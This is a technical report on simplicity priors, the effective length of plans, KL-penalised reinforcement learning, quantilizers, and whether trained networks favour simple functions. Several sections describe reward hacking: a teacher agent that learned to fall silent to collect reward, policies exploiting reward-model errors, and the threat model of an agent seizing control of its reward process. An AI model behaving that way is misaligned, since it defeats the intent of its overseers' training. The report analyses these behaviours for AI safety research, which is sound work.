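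Effective length also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the other nine actions at each step of the 40-step plan share the remaining 20% equally, this change lowers the probability of each step in the plan from 80% to 40% and raises the plan's effective length from 12.9 bits to 52.9. Pendurkar and Sharon likewise conclude that when a model is accurate, a higher temperature should make the search take longer. Anyone who quotes a plan's effective length therefore has to give the temperature as well.

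### Are learned plans like random plans?

Bensinger applies the argument about random plans to real systems by claiming that current machine learning is on track to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. A footnote adds that neither is a particularly good approximation. Bensinger argues that people usually trust plans because the plans are weak or because human brains produced them, but that AI systems lack the psychology all humans share and won't stay weak.

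In the comments, AI researcher Quintin Pope asked why plan length in an existing formal language should describe training any better than it describes human learning. Human brains are also the product of a search within a search, since evolution shaped how people learn. Pope argued that if such searches tended to produce random-looking plans, human plans would look random too, and they don't.

Another commenter took Bensinger to mean random relative to human plans, and pointed out that humans don't look random to other humans. In this report's terms, such a plan has a large effective length under the distribution of plans that people make. This version of the claim can be stated without a formal language, but supporting it requires evidence about how far an AI's action model departs from the human distribution.

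A commenter called dxu asked why we should expect an AI to sample the same kinds of plans as we do if its learning biases differ at all from ours. Pope replied that people's biases also differ from one another's without making everyone's goals incompatible, and that training on human data gives networks somewhat human-like biases. Someone who sided with dxu suggested restating Bensinger's argument as the claim that human plans have unusual features that come from biology and culture, that artificial networks will lack those features, and that instrumental convergence makes the resulting plans dangerous. They put the burden of proof on anyone who expects things to be fine.

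This restated argument is better because it is about the systems people build. But it still needs an estimate of how the action model distributes probability across plans. An action model could differ from people in the words it uses or the chess openings it plays most often without giving any more probability to plans that kill people.

### The cost of restraint in a language learned from people

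Wentworth expected dangerous plans to be shorter because human values take many bits to describe. A model trained on human text has already learned a lot about what people want and how they usually behave. People who write plans for a laboratory project rarely mention that nobody should be killed, and their plans hardly ever involve killing anyone. For an action model that has learned this pattern, restraint is the default and takes almost no extra bits to specify.

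Harmful steps, however, may add many bits. If a plan needs three steps that the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 each, they add about 30 bits, which is more than the 20-bit advantage the dangerous plan had from being shorter.

This protection applies only to steps that look unusual in context. Renting computers, hiring a laboratory and copying files are all ordinary, but a plan can combine ordinary steps into something disastrous. If each step of a 40-step plan has a probability of 80%, the plan takes 12.9 bits to encode, whatever it leads to. The world model might predict the disaster, but a system that uses that prediction only to estimate the chance of success wouldn't count it against the plan. The context can also make harmful steps probable, since human text includes crime novels and accounts of war.

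Conditioning on success could remove the protection. Suppose an action model assigns a combined probability of one in a million to plans that no person would write, and 1 in 100 of those plans would achieve brain emulation. If 1 in 1,000 human-like plans would also achieve it, the odds are 100,000 to 1 that a successful plan is human-like. But if only one in a trillion would, the odds are 10,000 to 1 that a successful plan is one that no person would write.

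The two sides can therefore agree about what an action model usually proposes and still disagree about its successful plans for a very hard task. Bensinger deliberately chose an example far beyond what people can now do. But people regularly use long series of fairly ordinary experiments to achieve things that no earlier generation could. If such a series could achieve brain emulation, human-like plans could have a reasonable chance of success. Reinforcement learning, however, rewards a model for results and can shift probability towards unusual plans that work.

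### Predicting people and planning like them

The commenter who distinguished the two priors also made a much stronger claim, that language models are "extremely human, not alien at all". The commenter argued that training one network on the outputs of others copies what the originals compute, so a language model is a distillation of human thought. The commenter also cited research finding similar internal representations in language models and the parts of the brain that process language.

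Bensinger had already rejected this inference in the post, arguing that a system doesn't need to be a human to model humans, just as a weather model doesn't need to be a cloud. If a system trained by imitation became able to design a brain emulation, Bensinger would expect it to contain a complex and alien process that happened to be good at imitation. Bensinger also wasn't sure that GPT-like systems could get that far.

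Critics in the comments added that similar data and objectives don't guarantee similar thinking. An AIXI agent with unlimited computing power could learn from the same data as people and have a similar objective, yet nobody would expect it to represent the world as they do. The critics also found the brain studies insufficient, because two systems can encode information in statistically similar ways without sharing the concepts that matter for choosing a plan.

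In reply, the commenter conceded that a shared world model isn't enough, since two AIXI agents could have exactly the same beliefs but different rewards, and end up killing each other. The commenter's hope rests instead on the training data, because records of human thought contain plans and value judgements as well as facts. Safety then depends on whether the action model is human-like, because even a world model that represents people perfectly could be combined with any action model.

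An action model could also produce human-like plans through alien internal workings. Another commenter pointed out that someone with a good predictor can ask it how a person would do a task and then follow that plan, instead of asking it to do the task. The cloud comparison is not an objection to this suggestion, since a good weather forecast is useful however the computer arrives at it.

Predicting human plans well limits how often a model can propose plans that people would never make. Suppose the model gives such plans a total probability of b. That leaves 1 − b for the plans people do make, so the model's average log loss on human plans is at least log2(1/(1 − b)) bits above the lowest possible loss. This excess is the KL divergence between the human distribution and the model's. If it is 0.01 bits per plan, b is at most 0.7%, but if it is 1 bit, b could be as high as 50%.

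An error of one bit per plan is only 0.001 bits per token in a plan of 1,000 tokens, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss on human text precisely enough to measure an error that small. The limit also holds only for prompts like those in the training data. People have never written a working plan for fast brain emulation, so the model has no human distribution to match for that task, and low loss elsewhere doesn't determine what it would propose.

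In a separate discussion, a critic of the post argued that a model could still acquire human values. Searching for a plan involves judging which options are worth pursuing as well as predicting their results, so a model that learns the human way of searching probably also learns some of the human way of judging. The opposing view is that the brain's mechanisms for intelligence are largely separate from its mechanisms for values, so a model could learn one without the other.

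### Measuring the resemblance

Pendurkar and Sharon's 2026 results address only part of this dispute. They show that language models trained largely on human text often give higher probability to steps that lead to a correct answer. The scoring doesn't measure whether the plans resemble human ones, because a Blocksworld plan counts as correct if the blocks end up in the right place, even if no person would have moved them that way.

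The Sokoban network, by contrast, learned its action model from rewards alone. Its solutions averaged 39.8 moves, against 51.6 for LAMA, a conventional planning program. Its implicit prior was very good at finding plans, but the network had no human examples to make that prior resemble a person's. Replacing plan length with a learned prior therefore doesn't by itself make plans human-like, and any resemblance has to come from the data and the training objective.

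The light-switching puzzles could be used for a more direct test. Researchers could give the same puzzles to people and language models, and keep only the programs that work. They could then fit a model of human choices to some of the people's programs, and use it to calculate the effective length of the remaining human programs and of the language models' programs. If the language models' programs are many bits longer by this measure, the language models plan differently from people even when both succeed. Repeating the test on harder puzzles would show whether the gap grows with difficulty, but only for puzzles that people can still solve.

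## What optimisation does to a learned prior over actions

Reinforcement learning changes an action model by making rewarded outputs more probable. To limit how far the trained policy moves from the base model, developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence, so that training aims to maximise

average reward − b × KL(π from π0).

Here π is the trained policy, π0 is the base model and b is the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(x)/π0(x)) over the outputs x that the trained policy produces.

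### How many bits a unit of reward is worth

The best policy under this objective is

π(x) = π0(x) × exp(r(x)/b) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward for x and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this in a few lines. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the objective, so r(x) − b × ln(π(x)/π0(x)) must be the same for every output. Solving for π(x) gives the formula. In the terms of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the result is a posterior distribution. The base model is the prior, and exp(r(x)/b) plays the part of the evidence.

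Reward therefore shortens an output's effective length by r(x)/(b ln 2) bits, up to a constant that all outputs share. At b = 0.1, one extra unit of reward offsets 10 nats, or 14.4 bits, of improbability. The strange 8-step plan from the earlier example took 40.3 more bits than the familiar 40-step one. The two plans would become equally probable if the strange one earned 2.8 more units of reward than the familiar one, or only 0.28 more at b = 0.01.

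If success earns 1 and failure 0, a plan that works with probability s has an average reward of s, so the formula multiplies the plan's prior probability by exp(s/b), whereas weighting plans by their chance of success multiplies it by s. In the original two-plan example, the safe plan was 20 bits shorter but worked 30% of the time, against 90% for the dangerous one. Under the weighting rule, the dangerous plan's greater reliability offset 1.6 bits of its extra length. Under the formula, it offsets 8.7 bits at b = 0.1 and all 20 at b = 0.043, where the two plans become equally probable. As b approaches zero, the policy picks the plan most likely to succeed. The strength of the penalty therefore determines which reading of Bensinger's argument the training resembles.

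Real training only approximates this optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the usual algorithms optimise substitutes for the objective, so the formula describes the target of training, which the trained model may not match.

### Penalties on length

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that if the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, a model gets the same reward for a correct answer of 50 tokens as for one of 2,000. The formula then leaves the odds between those two answers unchanged from the base model.

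Subtracting c units of reward for each token multiplies the probability of an n-token output by exp(−cn/b), so each token adds c/(b ln 2) bits to the effective length. This penalty adds an explicit prior over length to the implicit one. With b = 0.1 and c = 0.001, each token adds 0.0144 bits, and 1,000 extra tokens cancel one unit of reward.

Developers use length penalties to make reasoning models cheaper to run. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common version, in which the reward is 1 − γn for a correct answer of n tokens and 0 for a wrong answer. The factor γ has to be small, because at γ = 0.001 a correct answer of more than 1,000 tokens would get a lower reward than a wrong one.

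Simply adding a length penalty to the reward for correctness often makes models less accurate. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) describes training runs that collapse because the penalty starts to dominate once responses pass a certain length. *DLER* (2025) instead attributes the lost accuracy to the optimisation methods. It uses the simplest penalty, zero reward for any response over a fixed limit, and reports that the choice of algorithm matters more than the design of the penalty.

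Other methods are more selective. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) mainly penalises steps that do little to raise the model's probability of the correct answer. This shortened reasoning by 64.3% on average and raised accuracy by 5.7%. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists further approaches, such as lowering the token limit gradually during training or making the penalty depend on how often the model solves a problem.

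All of these penalties count the tokens a model writes, most of which are reasoning, rather than the actions in a plan. A 70-character program that produces a million Tower of Hanoi moves would receive almost no penalty, while a long deliberation that ends in a single action would receive a large one. Length penalties therefore don't make a reasoning model sample Bensinger's short plans.

### Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers

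A developer can also use reward without any further training. In best-of-n sampling, the base model produces n outputs and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that if no two outputs have the same reward, the chance of ending up with x is

F(x)^n − F⁻(x)^n,

where F(x) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) is the probability that it scores lower. F(x) − F⁻(x) is the base model's probability of x, and it follows that best-of-n makes no output more than n times as probable as before. A sample of 1,000 can therefore shorten an output's effective length by at most 10 bits.

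Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-n as ln(n) − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound. For example, if the base model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69), however large n is.

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a related rule, the quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It ranks the base model's actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. Each action in that fraction becomes at most 1/q times as probable, and the rest become impossible. If the base model has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance. Any measure of expected harm also rises by at most a factor of 1/q, as long as harm can't be negative. According to MIRI's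 *New paper* (2015), Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

Sampling until an output passes a fixed threshold amounts to quantilizing. If a draw passes with probability w, this takes 1/w draws on average, and the KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/w). Suppose no output may become more than ten times as probable as it was under the base model. Under this limit, the best of ten samples beats a random output from the base model at most 91% of the time, with a KL divergence of at most 1.4 nats. Sampling from the top tenth wins 95% of the time, but its KL divergence is 2.3 nats. For a given KL divergence, however, Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-n has the higher win rate. The limit on the worst case matters more for avoiding rare disasters, because KL divergence is an average.

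A quantilizer's limit is less reassuring if the best plan is fairly probable. If that plan's base probability is at least q, it fills the whole top fraction, so the quantilizer always chooses it. With q = 2^-20, this happens whenever the best plan's effective length is 20 bits or less.

Repeated choices also weaken the limit. If an agent quantilizes ten separate decisions with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 10^10 times as probable as under the prior. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

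The base distribution also has to be safe. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model prompted to act as a good and capable person. Taking the best of many samples makes the result more capable but less predictable, because it moves the result away from what the model usually writes. A sample might also come from the model playing a deceptive AI that pretends to be a good person. The method also needs many samples, since a million provide only about 20 bits of selection. A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems without a generative model, not safer than the model itself, and that an unsafe training distribution was the bigger problem.

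The base distribution helps guard against plans that build a capable planner and follow its advice, which a simplicity prior strongly favours. If the base model assigns very low probability to handing control to such a planner, a quantilizer will rarely do it, even if doing so would work very well.

### When the reward contains errors

Strong selection also favours outputs that exploit errors in the reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n eventually produces such outputs as n grows.

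A KL penalty doesn't always prevent this. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true utility plus an error. The penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose an error larger than t has probability 1/t². An agent that raises the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% adds at least 10 to its average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. Raising the probability of errors above a million from 10^-12 to 10^-5 also adds at least 10, but with a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. The agent can therefore stay very close to the base model and get a very large reward without being any more useful.

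If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the penalty can instead raise true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, and both looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with extreme rewards. A policy that used the highest-reward input they found 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised average reward by less than 0.03. Bounding the reward rules out the heavy-tailed problem.

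### Why an imitator can't rule out simple behaviour

Even with a bounded reward, a KL limit can fail because the base model only imitates the people it learned from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a small KL budget can allow nearly optimal policies that those people would never follow.

One problem is that KL divergence is asymmetric. Suppose people never press a certain button, while an imitator and a trained agent each press it with probability 0.1%. The imitator is an excellent predictor of people, since their KL divergence from it is about 0.001 nats. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from people is infinite because it sometimes presses a button that they never press.

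The theorem concerns an ideal imitator, ξ, which predicts people's actions by Solomonoff induction. A utility function U gives every possible history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. Let h be the history so far, and let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. Let V* be the highest expected utility that any policy could achieve from here, according to ξ's predictions of the environment. Then for every v below V*, there is a policy with an expected utility above v whose KL divergence from ξ is at most Δ bits, where

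Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) + d.

ξ(h) is the probability that ξ gave to the history. The constant d covers the code for a search and a few other operations, and is the same for every utility function, event and lifetime. The KL divergence covers all the agent's remaining actions, under whichever observations make it largest.

The proof has four steps:

1. Write a program that searches for a policy with an expected utility above v and then follows it. The program needs a description of U, and it uses the product v × ξ(h) to tell when to stop searching.
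2. For every program in ξ's mixture, make a copy that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to the policy from step 1. The copy is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^-Δ times the original's.
3. E had never happened before, so each copy has made the same predictions as its original. The data therefore haven't changed the odds between them.
4. Since every program has a copy, the copies together have at least 2^-Δ of the total weight. ξ therefore gives every future sequence of actions at least 2^-Δ times the probability that the policy from step 1 gives it, which limits the KL divergence to Δ bits.

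These copies resemble the concept "saferous" from the earlier puzzle because they match trustworthy behaviour until E happens, so no data from before E can rule them out.

A perfect optimiser with a budget of Δ bits would do at least as well as the policy in the theorem, so the budget doesn't prevent danger if every policy with a utility above v is dangerous. The theorem doesn't show that this condition often holds, but Cohen and colleagues assume it does. For example, an agent might be able to guarantee itself maximal reward only by taking control of the process that provides it.

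Most of the terms in Δ can be small. "Add up the rewards" is a short utility function, and v can be any number that makes the product easy to describe. If ξ(h) is around 2^-1,000,000, a few dozen bits are enough to specify a product that puts v within 1% of V*. The switch also adds to the KL divergence only once. If Δ is 200 bits and the agent takes a million actions, the average is 0.0002 bits per action, so a limit on the average KL divergence per action would hardly constrain the agent.

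More training data helps very little. As the agent gains experience, an event has to be more complicated to be new, so K(E) rises. But an agent can imitate people until something simple and new happens, then behave differently. After a billion steps, for example, reaching step 10^12 is still a future event, and it takes only a few bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The term for v × ξ(h) can also grow, but only roughly with the logarithm of the history's length.

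Limiting total variation distance, another common measure of how far apart two distributions are, is worse than limiting KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues show that with a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more probable are those that maximise expected utility, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person. A limit on KL divergence at least guarantees that whatever is impossible under the base policy stays impossible.

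### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also looked for this kind of failure in a real language model. Their base model was Mixtral-8x7B, and they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral playing the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on another model's rating of how positive the reply was. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

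The agent had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats (14.4 or 28.9 bits) for the whole episode. The researchers built the budget into the network because a constant penalty per token had proved hard to tune. With a constant penalty, the agent either ignored the penalty after finding a rewarding strategy or never learned anything useful. They ran three experiments with the larger budget and four with the smaller one, and discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

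The agents fell silent because if the teacher said nothing and the student said nothing back, the empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more rewards. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it in the first few turns to establish this pattern, then needed almost none to continue it. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it couldn't force the student to stay silent, but it used most of its budget trying and partly succeeded.

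Doubling the episode length without changing the budgets halved the average KL divergence per token. But empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the policy with less optimisation:

| Comparison | Winner | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
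| 20 nats against base model | Base model | 88.7% (±3.6) | 96.0% (±2.2) |
| 10 nats against base model | Base model | 84.7% (±4.1) | 71.0% (±5.1) |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 10 nats | 82.3% (±4.3) | 85.7% (±4.0) |

Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. They infer that the agent's behaviour was further from humans' than from Mixtral's. This is a guess, because they had no human teachers to compare the agent with.

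The experiment supports the idea that reinforcement learning can amplify a simple behaviour that the base model hasn't ruled out, while diverging little from that model. It didn't test whether nearly optimal policies are usually simple. Silence was probably optimal for this reward, but its optimality didn't make it simple. The base model, Mixtral, isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, and the agent wasn't capable enough to discover the kind of takeover that motivates the theorem. The experiment also didn't vary the amount of training data for the base model, so the claim about slow growth is supported only by the mathematics.

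Other trained agents have taken unintended shortcuts. Kwa and colleagues mention one that scored highly in a racing game without completing the course, and Cohen and colleagues cite agents that exploited errors in a simulator. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that with enough computing power, language models learn to exploit rewards for length, and that penalising repetition reduces the problem. These shortcuts earned more reward than the intended behaviour, which is enough to explain them. Showing that simplicity also played a part would require comparing how many bits the shortcut and the intended solution took under the base model.

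### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a "pessimistic" one. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.

Suppose two models remain. One assigns two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other assigns them 60% and 40%. The pessimistic imitator takes the actions with probabilities of 60% and 10%, and asks a person for help the other 30% of the time.

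If the remaining models include the true model of the demonstrator, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so a budget for the first also limits the second. If the demonstrator would never do something, an agent with a finite budget can't do it either. The copies in the earlier proof can't change this, because the imitator gives an action zero probability if any remaining model does.

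The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true model. If the true model takes 1,000 bits to describe, 95% confidence requires α to be below about 2^-1004. With α that small, the imitator has to keep models with almost no support, and disagreement among them leads to requests for help.

These requests become rarer over time, since the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. But a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this condition and mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. People would have to remain available, and an agent that waits for them could lose to one that doesn't.

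The imitator is also intractable, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. An ensemble of models could approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might leave out the one model that would have prevented the catastrophe. They also accept that preventing radically inhuman behaviour could limit how far an agent surpasses people.

### Does reinforcement learning leave the base model's distribution?

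In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained with rewards for results that a program can check, such as a correct final answer or code that passes its tests. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers took the hardest problems each model could solve in another set, GSM8K, and read the reasoning behind the correct answers. They found valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's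 25. Training seemed to make some of the solutions the base model already produced more frequent, at the expense of others.

This is a modest change in bits. If a base model solves a problem once in 128 attempts, its correct answers have a combined effective length of 7 bits, and a reward of 1 at b = 0.1 is equivalent to twice that. Staying within the base model's distribution is weak evidence of safety, since the silent teachers needed at most 28.9 bits.

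*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that standard training can't reach outputs with zero probability, and can lose others because it uses a finite sample. Since a language model gives some probability to almost any text, the practical limit comes from sampling. A solution that takes 60 bits to specify under the model has a probability of 2^-60, so it would almost never appear and training would have nothing to reward.

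But training on easier problems can bring such a solution within reach by making its steps more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the obstacle a "multiplicative barrier", because the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If training raises the probability of each step in a 40-step plan from 80% to 95%, without adding any new steps, the plan's effective length falls from 12.9 bits to 3 and the chance of completing it rises from about 1 in 7,500 to 1 in 8.

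*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also found gains that don't show up in the overall pass@256 score. During training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped being able to solve a larger number of others. A model that fails a problem 256 times could still have a success rate of nearly 1% on it, so the base model may already have been able to solve the newly solved problems occasionally.

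Studies of the networks' internal workings give mixed evidence on whether training builds anything new. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and active by the end, which suggests that it does. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the distribution of final outputs but not the network's internal representations of arithmetic errors. The two studies looked at different features, so both findings could be right.

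The effect of reinforcement learning seems to depend largely on how close the base model already is to solving the task. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), it mostly sharpens selection where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the edge of the model's abilities. Longer training may also matter. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites ProRL, a 2025 project in which the range of solvable problems kept growing on some difficult coding tasks and levelled off on others. Yue and colleagues themselves expected that getting past the base model's limits might require more training and repeated interaction with an environment, and a plan for something like brain emulation would involve both.

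## Measuring which functions trained networks favour

Many different settings of a neural network's weights can fit the same training data and still behave differently on everything else. If training resembled sampling from a simplicity prior, facts about that prior could help predict what a trained network does with new inputs. People who think that it does often merge three claims:

1. Random weights usually produce simple functions.
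2. Gradient descent, the standard training method, finds each function about as often as a random search for weights that fit the data would.
3. The favoured functions are simple in the sense of having low Kolmogorov complexity.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, gradient descent could match a random search even if random weights mostly produced complicated functions.

### The functions that random weights produce

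The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings can give the same function, so random weights produce some functions far more often than others.

A network with a single unit can take two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and output 1 if ax + by + c is greater than 0 and 0 otherwise. If a, b and c can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve give the function that always outputs 0, and four give the one that always outputs 1. Eleven other functions, such as "x and y", come from one setting each. No setting gives the remaining three of the 16 possible functions, which include "x and y differ".

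In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis examined larger networks that take seven such inputs. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so each function is a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions. As a computable substitute for K, they used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a string keeps repeating earlier patterns. They found that the probability of a function f under random weights was at most roughly

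P(f) ≈ 2^(−aC(f) + b),

where C(f) is this complexity and a and b are constants. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, point out a weakness in this early work. Nobody could change the strength of the bias much, so it was hard to show that the bias, and not some other property of the networks, made them predict well.

The 2025 study solved this with networks in which a wider spread of random weights weakens the preference for simple functions. The networks had ten layers of 40 units, and the researchers drew 100 million settings of the weights. With a standard deviation of 1, a function's probability fell roughly as 2^-K, where K is the Lempel-Ziv estimate of its complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows as about 2^K, which offsets this fall, so every level of complexity had a similar total probability.

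With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But complex functions outnumbered them by an even larger factor, so almost every function drawn was complex. A small change in the slope can have this effect. If probability fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead, functions of complexity 100 would together be 32 times as probable as functions of complexity 50.

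Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked among these at random did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones. The strongly biased networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, and the weakly biased ones a more complex function. Both did badly when the target was very complex. Averaged over all possible targets, no learner beats any other, so a bias towards simplicity helps only if real-world targets tend to be simple.

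Weakening the bias also made predictions worse for networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs. When the researchers gave some of the digits wrong labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the strongly biased networks shrank.

The study is good evidence that random weights favour simple functions in small classification networks, provided the weights aren't spread too widely. It is less informative about large language models. The study suggests that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds.

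### Does gradient descent behave like a random search?

Drawing random weights repeatedly until they fit every training example would produce a function f with probability P(f) divided by the total probability of all the functions that fit. Nobody can do this directly for a realistic task, because random weights almost never classify thousands of images correctly. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) estimated these probabilities with Gaussian processes, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. They compared the estimates with the results of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples.

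In the main experiment, networks learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Each trained on 10,000 images, and the researchers defined its function by the labels it gave to 100 others. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 ways to label 100 images, but when the researchers trained a million networks and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process, the same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability in both cases. For each of these labellings, the two probabilities were usually within a factor of ten of each other. SGD mislabelled 1.88% of the test images on average, and the random search 1.61%. The researchers found broadly similar agreement with other kinds of network, with film reviews and radar data, and with several variants of SGD.

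The 2025 study tested the same idea differently, by multiplying the prior by the chance that a function would fit a random set of examples. With 64 examples, that chance is only about 0.1% for a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs. This gave a good prediction of how complex the functions found by SGD would be.

These comparisons can't detect differences in the probabilities of very improbable functions. If some behaviour had a probability of 10^-9 under a random search and 10^-7 under SGD, a million runs would probably miss it in both cases. Labels on 100 images also give little evidence about what a network does with unusual inputs. The details of training matter somewhat too. A common approximation to gradient descent, which assumes infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps, missed labellings that made up about a third of SGD's probability.

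Quintin Pope cites *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2021) against the claim, and the paper describes networks for which the claim is false. It studies a network in which every trainable weight is either +1 or −1. A simpler hidden network generates the labels, and a random search is equally likely to find any setting of the weights that fits them.

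Using methods from statistical physics, the researchers calculated that nearly all these settings have no other solutions close by and predict new examples poorly. Exponentially rarer solutions lie in dense clusters and predict much better. Simulated annealing, which is designed to sample all solutions with equal probability, found typical solutions in small networks, and these made about as many errors as the theory predicted. It stopped finding solutions as the networks grew. Three algorithms that are more efficient, including a modified form of SGD, found the rare clustered solutions instead.

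The physics calculations also predict when training will fail. In one version of the model, solutions exist below about 1.045 training examples per weight, but the dense regions of solutions break apart at about 0.906. In a test with slightly different settings, no algorithm found a solution beyond the point where these regions break apart. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) describes a similar gap for a single-layer network that has to memorise random labels. Solutions exist up to 0.83 examples per weight, but learning probably becomes hard at about 0.77. Some of these calculations are not rigorous proofs.

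This objection applies less clearly to ordinary networks, whose weights can take many values. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) mentions an extension to shallow networks with continuous weights, where rare, wide minima coexist with far more numerous narrow ones. But a random search finds a region with probability proportional to its volume. If one region is 1% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions, it has about 21,000 times the volume, so a few wide regions can have more total volume than many narrow ones. Baldassi and colleagues also trained several networks with continuous weights and found that SGD reached wide, flat regions. This fits their theory, but it doesn't show that a random search would have ended up elsewhere.

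Random search is a good first approximation to training for wide networks on easy classification tasks, but the results for networks with ±1 weights show that this doesn't hold in general. Neither group tested large language models, so using random weights as a stand-in for training one requires separate evidence.

### In what sense are the favoured functions simple?

Any function that random weights often produce must have a fairly short description. As in the coding theorem, K(f) is at most log2(1/P(f)) plus a constant, here for describing the network and the distribution of its weights. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?* thought that a general theorem of this kind was not very interesting, because its limit is just the length of an obvious program. The post's author replied that, in practice, probabilities often seem to come fairly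 close to the theorem's limit.

That reply matters because the theorem doesn't imply that simple functions are common. The function "x and y differ" has a very short description, but the single-unit network never produces it. How often a network produces a given simple function depends on its design.

The experiments also use substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity (K). Lempel-Ziv complexity would rate the first million binary digits of π about as complex as a million random bits, although a short program can generate them. Changing the reference computer could easily change K by more than the 128 bits needed to list a whole function. For images, both of Mingard's studies used the share of images whose label a small change could alter. This share measures how intricate the boundary between the labels is, which may not match program length.

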